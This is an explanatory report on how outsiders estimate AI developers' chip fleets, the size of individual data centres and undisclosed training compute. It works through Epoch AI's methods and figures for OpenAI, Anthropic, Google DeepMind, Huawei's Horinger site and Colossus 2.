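OpenAI is the only leading developer to have published its total capacity over several years: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted the 2025 figure into a number of chips in several steps.

| Step | Middle value | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed power | 1,900 MW | fixed |
| Rounding | 0 MW | −34 to +34 MW |
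| Correction if the figure is facility power | ×0.99 | ×0.73 to ×1.05 |
| Other error in the figure | ×1.04 | ×0.90 to ×1.20 |
| **IT power** | **1,950 MW** | **1,441 to 2,291 MW** |
| Lag between sale and use | 1 quarter | 0.5 to 2 quarters |
| IT equipment outside the servers | ×1.14 | ×1.00 to ×1.35 |
| **Compute** | **1.74 million H100e** | **1.25 to 2.19 million H100e** |

Epoch AI had two reasons for giving the IT power reading a 90% chance. Technology companies usually quote power that way, and the facility reading would leave OpenAI with just over a million H100e, which seemed surprisingly low. The second reason uses an expectation about the answer to interpret the evidence. This is legitimate if the expectation has independent support, but the estimator can't then count that support again as confirmation of the result.

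Converting megawatts to chips requires the power per chip. An H100 server draws 1,275 watts per chip. Multiplying by 1.14 to include IT equipment outside the server gives 1,453 watts, so a megawatt of IT power supports 688 H100s. The rougher figure of 1,380 watts of facility power left out that equipment. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts on the same basis as the 1,453-watt figure but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e, about three-quarters more compute than a megawatt of H100s.

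OpenAI doesn't publish its mix of chips, so Epoch AI assumed that the mix it added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling worldwide, shifted by the lag. In Epoch AI's simplest example, Nvidia sells equal numbers of two chips, one drawing 1,500 watts and the other 1,000. A customer adding 100 megawatts would then add 60 megawatts of the first chip and 40 of the second.

The lag matters because Nvidia began selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024. If they took six months to reach OpenAI, more of its 2025 expansion consisted of Hoppers, and its total compute was lower. Uncertainty about the lag alone changes the estimate by a factor of about 0.83 to 1.16. At the middle values, OpenAI ended 2025 with roughly three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, plus some older A100s, and its fleet averaged about 890 H100e per megawatt. Multiplying that by 1,950 megawatts gives the estimate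 of 1.74 million H100e.

OpenAI may not have bought the same mix of chips as everyone else. It could have received new chips early as a favoured customer, or late if its cloud providers had trouble installing them. The total would have been about 1.3 million H100e if all 1.3 gigawatts added in 2025 had been Hoppers, and about 2 million if it had all been GB200s. Even an extreme error in the mix would therefore leave the estimate inside the published range, provided the power figure was right.

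### Converting OpenAI's spending to chips

Epoch AI also estimated OpenAI's compute from reports that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. The estimate for the end of 2025 was 1.64 million H100e (90% range 1.14 to 2.41 million), within 6% of the estimate based on power. The estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 506,000 (297,000 to 773,000) based on spending and 384,000 (276,000 to 485,000) based on power.

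The spending method has to turn a total for a year into a rate on one day. If spending grows by a constant percentage, the annual rate at the boundary between two years is

rate = T × ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g)

where T is the earlier year's total and g is the later total divided by the earlier one. For OpenAI, g is 2.4, so the rate at the end of 2024 would be about $10.2 billion a year, half as much again as the company spent during 2024. Dividing by the price of a chip for a year gives the number of chips.

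The spending estimate would fall to 384,000 only if the rate at the end of 2024 were about $7.7 billion, with most of the growth coming later in 2025. Timing probably can't explain the whole gap, because $7.7 billion is only slightly above the average rate for 2024. OpenAI's power capacity tripled during that year, so its bill should have been much higher in December than in January.

Price may explain more, because rents for H100s fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to the low $2s during 2024, and a company tied to earlier contracts would have received fewer chips for its money. The reported bills may also cover costs other than chips. Rounding adds a small error to the power figures. A reported 0.6 gigawatts could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.65, an error of up to 8% either way, while the same rounding at 1.9 gigawatts gives an error of under 3%.

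Epoch AI kept the power estimate for both years because OpenAI had stated its capacity at those dates and the spending method needs more assumptions. The two methods' ranges overlap, so they don't contradict each other. But their close match at the end of 2025 doesn't show that either is accurate to within 6%, because they differed by about 30% a year earlier.

Nvidia's annual report offers a weaker check. It says that "one AI research and deployment company", a phrase OpenAI uses to describe itself, contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue through cloud providers. An estimate of 1.74 million H100e would be about 13% of everything Nvidia had sold, which is consistent with that statement, but many other figures would be too.

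### A rival's memo and a known campus

Anthropic has published no comparable power figure. The best available one is the 1.4 gigawatts in OpenAI's memo, a sales pitch to investors in which OpenAI argued that it was adding capacity faster than Anthropic. Quartz (2026) quoted a passage from the memo that described Anthropic's caution as "underestimating how fast demand would arrive". Tangermann, in *OpenAI's Latest Thing It's Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*, reported that Anthropic replied by citing a new deal with Google and Broadcom but gave no capacity figure. That Anthropic didn't correct OpenAI's number is only slight evidence that it was right, because Anthropic had reasons to keep the true one private.

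To convert the memo's figure, which it took as 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts, Epoch AI estimated the mix of chips. Amazon's Indiana campus, part of a programme called Project Rainier, had over 600 megawatts of Trainium2 chips by late 2025. Epoch AI concluded that Trainium2 made up about 52% of Anthropic's power, with a range of 35% to 70%. A megawatt of Trainium2 provides about 754 H100e, and a megawatt of the Nvidia and Google chips in the rest of the fleet about 977. The weighted average is about 865, so:

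1,377 MW × 865 H100e per MW ≈ 1.19 million H100e

The 90% range is 842,000 to 1.72 million. The share of Trainium2 has little effect on it, and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the power figure.

Anthropic's spending suggests a lower number. The company reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of what OpenAI spent, but according to the memo it had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. If Anthropic had paid as much per chip as OpenAI and grown at the same pace through the year, it would have had only about 700,000 H100e.

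The Indiana campus alone held about 470,000 H100e, and a site in Mississippi, which Anthropic probably also used, held about 200,000. Those two sites could account for nearly all of the 700,000, but Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia and Google chips, so a figure well above that is more plausible. Anthropic probably also paid less per unit of compute, since Trainium and TPU chips are cheaper, and its spending may have risen sharply near the end of the year. This reasoning supports a figure around a million better than 1.19 million specifically, which still depends on the memo.

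For the end of 2024 there was no power figure at all, so Epoch AI used spending. The bills of $2.5 billion for 2024 and $6.8 billion for 2025 imply a rate of about $4 billion a year at the boundary if growth was smooth. Allowing for growth to come later in 2025 brought the middle value down to $3.58 billion. At $1.95 per H100e-hour and 8,760 hours in a year:

$3.58 billion ÷ ($1.95 × 8,760) ≈ 209,000 H100e

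The range of 145,000 to 298,000 is proportionally about as wide as the 2025 range. The newspaper reports had a smaller error than the rival's memo, but the price and the timing of the growth added enough uncertainty to offset that.

### A chain of shares at Google DeepMind

Google owns more AI compute than any other company, so the estimate for Google DeepMind starts with a tighter upper limit. Epoch AI estimated that Google owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025, about three-quarters of it in TPUs. Allowing for the installation lag, 69% of this, or 3.42 million H100e, was operational, with a 90% range of 2.62 to 4.55 million. The remaining step is to estimate DeepMind's share of that operational compute.

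That share combines DeepMind's part of the cloud half of Google's compute with its part of the internal half. The cloud half runs the Gemini models that businesses pay to use and also includes chips rented to outside customers. Epoch AI reasoned that Google sold less AI to businesses than Anthropic or OpenAI did, and that Anthropic's compute for serving customers was probably under a million H100e. Gemini therefore probably used less than half of the cloud compute, and Epoch AI chose 35%, with a range of 20% to 60%.

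It chose 57% for the internal half, with a range of 40% to 80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported spending $16.76 billion in 2025 under a heading that consists mostly of shared AI research. If half of that paid for compute, at the low cost of Google's own chips, DeepMind would have had over a million H100e for research alone. Epoch AI thought this figure might be too high. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that about 40% of all Google's compute went to training at DeepMind. That would take up four-fifths of the internal half and leave little for running the Gemini app, search, maps and an advertising business about as large as Meta's.

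Half of 35% plus half of 57% is 46%, so:

4.98 million owned × 0.69 operational × 0.46 for DeepMind ≈ 1.58 million H100e

The 90% range is 1.01 to 2.55 million. Most of its width comes from uncertainty about DeepMind's share, the factor with the weakest evidence. If Google disclosed that the share was exactly 46%, the range would shrink to about 1.2 to 2.1 million. Better data on chip sales would narrow the range much less.

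Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presented these results alongside estimates for two other developers. The figures below come from its documentation.

| Developer | Main evidence | H100e, end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Its own power figures | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | Google's chips, then guessed shares | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
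| Anthropic | A rival's memo, a known campus | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | Meta's chips, then a guessed share | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | Company statements about two sites | 0.64 million | 0.59 to 0.79 million |

The middle values add up to about 6.2 million. That is 38% of the world's running AI compute if installation takes three months and about half if it takes six, so the estimates are below the ceiling.

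The estimates are only weak evidence that OpenAI had more compute than DeepMind. If the ranges are roughly lognormal and their errors are independent, the probability is about 60%, compared with about 92% that OpenAI had more than Anthropic. Epoch AI was more confident than this that OpenAI led Anthropic, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money during the year.

### Models that run on other companies' clouds

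Epoch AI's compute totals for OpenAI and Anthropic follow each company's own accounts. The OpenAI total therefore excludes the compute Microsoft uses to sell access to OpenAI's models, while the Anthropic total includes the compute Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to sell access to Anthropic's models.

The amounts are estimates too. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of the revenue from such sales, which was about half the gross profit on them. If the gross margin was between 40% and 80%, the partners received 20% to 40% of the revenue, so the sales came to between $0.9 billion and $1.8 billion. Epoch AI estimated roughly $1 billion, near the bottom of that range and a little over a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. Since Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training, these customers' use came to only about 10% of its total compute.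 For OpenAI, Epoch AI suggested in May 2026 that Microsoft's use would add around 25%, or 50% at most. By September, it had lowered its high estimate to 25%.

The choice affects the comparison more than either total:

| What counts | OpenAI | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As each company's accounts treat it | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 1.5 |
| Leaving it out for both | 1.74 million | 1.07 million | 1.6 |
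| Including it for both | 2.18 million | 1.19 million | 1.8 |

Following the accounts makes the companies look closer than applying either rule consistently does. The second row is better for questions about research, because a developer can't redirect a cloud company's chips to train its next model. The third is better for questions about how much the models are used, because a customer's request needs the same computation whichever company bills for it. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts probably didn't already include Microsoft's use, but if it did, adding 25% would count those chips twice.

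### Estimates for 2026

Evidence from the first half of 2026 allows a rough update for Anthropic. In May the company agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, about 280,000 H100e, and Epoch AI estimated that the Indiana campus grew by around 200,000. Adding both to the 1.19 million gives about 1.7 million H100e, close to what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The true figure was probably higher, because the total leaves out part of a second SpaceX site and any growth at Anthropic's other suppliers. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in those six months, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

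Dividing 2026 spending by 2025 rental prices would greatly overstate the number of chips. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month, starting in October 2026, for 110,000 GPUs. These are presumably Blackwells, equal to about 280,000 H100e, which makes the price about $4.50 per H100e-hour. A survey in August 2025 found prices of $1.30 to $1.60 on long contracts. Even at $1.60, Google's payments would imply almost 790,000 H100e, nearly three times the actual quantity. Anthropic may also be paying SpaceX a large premium.

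OpenAI's planned spending of $50 billion for 2026 needs the same caution. It is about three times the 2025 figure, and Epoch AI expected the company's compute to more than triple if newer chips give more compute per dollar. Epoch AI also cited outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Tripling or quadrupling its compute would give OpenAI 5 to 7 million H100e, but higher rents or construction delays could make that forecast too high.

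Announced deals are a poor guide to how much compute a company has running. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over a decade for up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026), but the target for that year was only about 1 gigawatt of Trainium chips. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reported that OpenAI had reached its 10-gigawatt target for the United States years early. OpenAI had signed contracts for 3 of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days and had only 1.9 gigawatts running a few months before, so most of the 10 must not have been running yet.

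The world's stock has also kept growing. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that compute sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, and that Broadcom shipped TPUs with 2 million H100e of compute in the third quarter of 2026, more than DeepMind's estimated total at the end of 2025. Until 2026 an estimator could assign every TPU to Google, but Broadcom planned to start selling them to other companies that year, including Anthropic. An estimate of DeepMind's compute for the end of 2026 will therefore also depend on the share of TPU sales that went to Google, which is uncertain.

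## Estimating the size of a data centre from outside

Some of the company estimates depended on the size of a single site, such as Amazon's campus in Indiana. Outsiders can estimate a site's size without the owner's help, because chips turn the electricity they draw into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outdoors. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the guide to its database of AI data centres, explains how to estimate IT power from the cooling equipment or the electrical supply, and then how to estimate chips and H100e from IT power.

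### Finding a site and reading the evidence

Epoch AI learns of sites from company announcements, news reports, other databases and satellite images. Sometimes it knows only the county and has to search images for the buildings. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers found a large area of freshly cleared land there, with buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

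A modern AI data centre looks much like a warehouse except for its fan-topped cooling units, rows of backup generators and electrical substation. Free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites are frequent but coarse. They show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, but counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less.

Building permits can show how many buildings a company plans. Data centres normally also need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the permit documents list each generator's capacity. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak. When they do, the generators' total capacity is a fair estimate of facility power. But at the largest AI sites, backup capacity is increasingly much smaller than peak power. Permits also describe plans, which can change. For example,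 Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in January 2025.

A substation indicates how much power a site can take from the grid, but some sites generate their own. Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile of SpaceXAI's data centres around Memphis, lists about 1,300 megawatts of generating capacity for Colossus 2, mainly from gas turbines and batteries on or near the site. The only grid power it lists is 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, so an estimate of Colossus 2 from grid records would have missed nearly all of its power supply.

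### From cooling equipment to H100e

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a model that predicts how much heat a unit can remove from its type, its floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove.

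One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model puts their combined capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit document for the building gives the capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute, and the industry's standard conversion is 4,396 watts for every 3 gallons a minute:

144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by less than 1%. The building's IT power must be somewhat lower, because cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Epoch AI normally assumes that facility power at a Google site is 1.2 times IT power, which would put the building's IT power between 175 and 210 megawatts.

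When the evidence is electrical, the estimator divides facility power by that ratio to get the power available for computing. Epoch AI uses 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information. Both are higher than the 1.08 in its guide to training compute because that figure reflects average energy use, while a site needs enough capacity for the hottest days. At Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, six sources put facility power at between 139 and 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4 would leave 105 megawatts for computing, and dividing by 1.2 would leave about 123.

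The next step converts IT power to chips:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

The server overhead covers processors, memory and networking inside the server, and the IT overhead of 1.14 covers equipment outside it. For non-Nvidia chips, Epoch AI uses a combined figure of 1.74, so a chip rated at 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power. If a company has disclosed how many chips it installed, Epoch AI works backwards from that number to IT power, and it trusts the result more than an estimate based on cooling. Otherwise it assumes the site holds whatever chips the owner was buying about three months before the site opened.

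| Step | Main assumption | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling equipment to IT power | Heat removed per unit | Up to ×2 either way in theory; 77% to 118% of the reference value in checks |
| Facility power to IT power | Ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 | About 17% between the two |
| IT power to chips | Type of chip, and how full the racks are | A megawatt of GB200s has about 75% more compute than a megawatt of H100s |
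| Chips to H100e | Peak speed on the data sheet | Small, unless the estimator misreads the sheet, which can double the result |

Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the errors are lognormal, 90% are within a factor of about 1.5. The true range may be wider, because the largest error in the checks was originally higher and Epoch AI then adjusted its cooling model using the same reference data. The 77% to 118% range therefore partly reflects how well the model was fitted to known cases.

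The range also assumes that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. At Fairwater, Epoch AI mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. An analyst who can't tell which of the two an image shows needs a mixture of the estimates for each. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch AI's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, so other people can check its arithmetic more easily than its reading of them.

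### Huawei's site in Horinger

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applied the method to a campus in Inner Mongolia that belongs to Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. Those in the northern zone had few cooling towers. AI servers tend to have more than ten times the industry's average power density, so Cottier and Bye judged these buildings unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the other two zones had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of IT power.

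Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish news article about the study, reports two cross-checks, which give 304 megawatts for the substation and 230 for the backup generators. Both are within about 20% of the cooling estimate. But if 304 megawatts is the most the substation can deliver, it couldn't power 286 megawatts of computing equipment and its cooling, which would take at least 343 megawatts at a ratio of total power to computing power of 1.2.

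Epoch AI's database entry, *Huawei Horinger*, has a lower figure of 216 megawatts, which fits the substation better. Epoch AI scaled the capacity down because about 76% of the racks in the surrounding Horinger New Area are reportedly occupied. With cooling, the site would need roughly 260 to 300 megawatts. However, the occupancy rate is for the whole area, and Huawei's AI buildings could be fuller or emptier than their neighbours.

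Three of the four buildings, with 170 of the 216 megawatts, appeared to be running by August 2026. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans had coloured ghost images around them, which happens when the blades move while the satellite records one colour after another. Cars were parked outside one building. The fourth building looked finished and, according to a local government announcement, passed a completion step in September. Epoch AI allowed three more months for fitting the servers and expected the building to start running in December.

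Cottier and Bye inferred the chips from Huawei's estimated sales, assuming four months between sale and use. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs, or one chip for every 1.5 kilowatts of IT power. Disclosures from Huawei suggest that a 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e:

105,000 × 0.76 ≈ 80,000 H100e

Including the 910Bs and after some rounding, the published total is 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about a factor of 2 either way. If the power estimate contributes a factor of 1.5 and the errors are independent, the chips and the occupancy rate together contribute about 1.7, so they add at least as much uncertainty as anything in the images. If every rack were full, the middle value would be about 107,000.

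Cottier and Bye checked the result against Huawei's total output. Horinger would have used about 11% of all the 910Cs sold by the end of March 2026, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. The check is weak because half or twice as many chips would also have been plausible.

### The comparison with Colossus 2

The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because SpaceX described it in a share prospectus. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* quotes the prospectus as listing a first cluster of about 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power", which Epoch AI took to mean server power. Multiplying by 1.14 gives 239 megawatts of IT power. An image from shortly before the cluster started showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts.

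The prospectus also listed a second cluster of 110,000 chips and a planned expansion of at least 220,000 more. Together these implied at least 830 megawatts of server power, or 946 megawatts of IT power. By June 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the site could support about 850 megawatts based on its cooling equipment and about 900 megawatts based on its turbines. Both estimates were within roughly 10% of the company's figure, which gave Epoch AI reason to believe that SpaceX had completed the expansion.

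| | Horinger | Colossus 2 | Horinger as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT power | 170 MW | 946 MW | 18% |
| H100e per megawatt | 476 | 1,175 | 41% |
| Compute | 81,000 H100e | 1,112,000 H100e | 7% |

Horinger has less than a fifth of Colossus 2's power, and each megawatt provides about two-fifths as much compute because Huawei's chips are less efficient. If the Colossus 2 figure is exact, Horinger's 90% range puts its compute at 3% to 13% of Colossus 2's. We can therefore safely conclude that Horinger is far smaller, but the 7% estimate is not precise. It also goes out of date quickly. Epoch AI later updated its figures for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts and 1.475 million H100e, which lowers the estimate to 5.5%.

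Ranking sites by power can give a different order from ranking them by compute. In Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), Amazon's Indiana campus came first in early November with 1,037 megawatts, ahead of Colossus 2 at 946. But its Trainium chips provided about 818,000 H100e, roughly a quarter less than Colossus 2.

### What images cannot show

Cooling equipment shows how much computing a building could support. Moving fans show that something inside is producing heat, but not how many racks are full or how hard the chips are working. Epoch AI says average power use at these sites is typically 60% to 80% of capacity. Uncertainty about utilisation also affects estimates of electricity use. Brownstein's *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* describes a Harvard-led study that used satellite images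 to list 403 large data centres in the United States. The researchers estimated that the sites used between 68 and 99 terawatt-hours in a year, depending on how hard they were running.

An image taken from above also cannot show which chips are in the racks. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists four models of Google's TPU at the site, based partly on which chips were available at the time. It projects that IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by the third quarter of 2028, while compute more than quadruples, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100e. Most of the projected growth in compute comes from assumptions about newer chips, and satellite images could confirm only the increase in power.

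Some sites can't be measured from their cooling. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, and Epoch AI's cooling model doesn't cover them. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

The user of a site is often a guess. Epoch AI marks Google DeepMind's use of the Omaha site as "speculative". Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 123,000 H100e, more than at Horinger. It describes the chips only as "possibly owned and used by ByteDance", the company behind TikTok. The names of Colossus 2's users, Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI, came from documents and announcements.

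Images don't show what the chips are doing either. The evidence that Horinger is for AI includes Huawei documents, but these describe servers designed for both training and running large models, so they don't show how the company divides its computing between the two. Metering a site's electricity would not fully settle how much computing it does. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that power measurements alone put only a loose limit on undeclared computation.

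### How much of the world's compute the datasets cover

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) compiled public data on more than 500 systems and estimated that its dataset captured only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity. Epoch AI's database of data centres, which adds satellite images and permits, covered an estimated 46% of the world's running AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. The two percentages don't measure quite the same thing, but coverage has clearly improved. Because the world's total compute is growing, the database has to keep adding capacity to maintain its share. It had 86 sites in September, when Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put coverage at 44%, and has since grown to 99.

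The range is wide partly because the total is an estimate based on chip sales. Epoch AI's data on who owns chips also overlap with its data on sites. Its figure for the chips xAI owns came from its analysis of xAI's data centres. To avoid circular reasoning, Epoch AI uses only the independent parts of the ownership data when it estimates what a site holds. Checking a company total against a list of sites can be circular for the same reason.

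Other inventories have similar gaps. Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring* reports that a Harvard-led study found 142 large data centres in Virginia and estimated that their use equalled about 15% of the state's electricity sales. Dominion Energy, the state's largest electricity seller, put data centres' share of its own Virginia sales at 28%. Some of the difference arises because the study counted only the largest type of data centre and Dominion doesn't supply the whole state. But Grist also reports that the study included only facilities its researchers could verify, so its estimates are probably too low.

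A site's absence from such a dataset is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a country has a particular undeclared site. If the dataset were as likely to include that site as the average chip, the site's absence would lower the probability only to 35%. The probability would be 41% at the low end of Epoch AI's coverage range and 17% at the high end.

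However, the average is a poor guide to any one site. Epoch AI covers the United States best, gives priority to large sites, mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024 and expects to have missed many under 100 megawatts. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence that a suspected site doesn't exist if it were a gigawatt campus in Texas than if it were a small building in a country that publishes no permits. The evidence should also be weaker if nobody has announced the site, because announcements and news reports are among the main ways Epoch AI finds data centres.

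Comparing the known sites with world chip sales wouldn't settle the matter, because Horinger's 81,000 H100e is only about 0.4% of the roughly 20 million sold by the end of 2025. That is too small to detect when the estimate of coverage ranges from 30% to 79%.

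## Estimating the compute behind an undisclosed training run

The number of chips at a site or in a company's fleet gives only an upper limit on the compute that went into one model. To estimate the actual amount, an outsider has to reconstruct the final training run, which produced the released model. Under the disclosure standard reproduced in *What Carries Forward?* (2026), developers should report the total compute for every stage of this run, to one significant figure. Experiments before the final run don't count toward the total. The main stages are pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and post-training, which shapes how it behaves. Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever led to success.

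### Counting operations

If a developer has published a model's size and the amount of training data, an estimator can count the operations:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, running the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. If the training goes through the same data twice, every token counts twice. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so:

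6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Epoch AI prefers this method when the figures are available, because it needs no assumption about utilisation. The factor of six is approximate, however. For the original transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 38% more, mainly because about 60 million of the model's 213 million parameters are in word lookup tables, which require no multiplication. Such tables make up a tiny share of a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, so the error is much smaller for those models.

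Using the wrong parameter count can cause a far larger error. Many recent models are *mixtures of experts*, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters belong in the formula. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B has 397 billion parameters but uses 17 billion per token, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 23.

### Guessing size from price and speed

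Developers of closed models rarely publish either number, but a model's price and speed give some indication of its size. Chips have to read the parameters from memory, so a larger model is slower or needs more chips to reach the same speed. Either makes its tokens more expensive.

Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated the size of OpenAI's GPT-4o from its price and speed. An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, cost $30 per million output tokens and produced at most about 55 tokens per second for each user. GPT-4o cost $10 and produced 100 to 150 tokens per second. Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200s, at $3 an hour each, could run GPT-4 and scaled-down versions of it. A version about an eighth of GPT-4's size matched GPT-4o's price and speed. Erdil assumed GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters, which gave GPT-4o around 200 billion. Erdil estimated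 around 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which cost $15 per million output tokens and produced about 60 tokens per second.

Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. One reason is that nobody outside the company knows the markup. If tokens sell for $10, they cost $6 to produce at a gross margin of 40%, but $2 at a margin of 80%. Prices can also change while a model's size stays the same. Lockwood, in *GPT-4.5*, lists OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at $150 per million output tokens and GPT-4o at $15, a ratio of 10. With Erdil's later GPT-4o price of $10, the ratio is 15. If size were proportional to price, GPT-4.5 would have 2 trillion parameters using Lockwood's GPT-4o price and 3 trillion using Erdil's.

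Batching weakens the link further. An operator who processes more requests together spends less on each token but makes each user wait longer, so the same model can run at different costs and speeds. An estimator therefore needs both the price and the speed, and should compare figures from the same date, because newer chips make any model cheaper to run.

Knowing a model's exact size would still leave its training compute uncertain. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B are the same size and cost about the same to run, but Meta trained the first on 2 trillion tokens and the second on about 15 trillion, which took over seven times as much compute. Developers also use *distillation*, training a small model to imitate a larger one, and the small model's price can't be used to estimate the compute that went into the larger one. Erdil thought that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both probably been distilled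 from larger models.

### Guessing size from what a model remembers

Two methods from 2026 don't use prices. In *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, Nikolić (2026) gave models fragments of 37 famous texts, such as *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked for the next word. Larger models memorize such texts better. Nikolić calibrated the method on 19 open-weight models that use all their parameters for every token, then tested it on 16 mixture-of-experts models. Its lower bound on total size was correct for all 16, but ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size.

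*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates the sizes of closed models from their scores on 1,400 factual questions. Many of the questions are obscure, such as the year a little-known institution opened. A model can't work out such facts by reasoning, so it has to store them in its parameters. Among 93 open-weight models, scores rose by about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in size. Li used this relationship to estimate the sizes of closed models, with a 90% range of about a factor of 3.2 in either direction.

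| Model | Lower bound from famous texts | Estimate from obscure facts | 90% range for that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 111 billion | 2.2 trillion | 0.68 to 6.9 trillion |
| GPT-5.4 | 111 billion | 1.1 trillion | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 433 billion | 1.6 trillion | 0.50 to 5.1 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 405 billion | 0.77 trillion | 0.24 to 2.5 trillion |

The two methods don't contradict each other, but the bound for GPT-4.1 is too low to add anything. The bound for Claude Sonnet 4.6 is useful because it rules out the part of Li's range below 405 billion parameters. The bounds are weak partly because Nikolić's largest reference model had 405 billion parameters, so comparing models directly could never show that a closed model was larger than that.

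Both methods give estimates that are too low for models that decline to answer. Li's estimates for successive versions of Claude Opus, run without extended reasoning, fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. Li attributes the drop to the later versions declining to answer more often, and does not think the models shrank.

Li's scores also track total parameters better than active ones, while the formula for compute needs the active ones. Take GPT-5.5, which Li put at 4.7 trillion parameters. In the mixtures of experts that Nikolić tested and whose names give both numbers, the active share ran from about 4% to 16%, so 8% is a reasonable middle. Suppose that OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 on 40 trillion tokens, give or take a factor of three:

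6 × (4.7 trillion × 0.08) × 40 trillion ≈ 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

If the errors are independent, the combined 90% range extends a factor of about 6 either way, from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. This range is probably too narrow, because the token count is a guess, the estimate leaves out reinforcement learning, and Li had only two open-weight models above a trillion parameters to calibrate against.

### Multiplying chips by time

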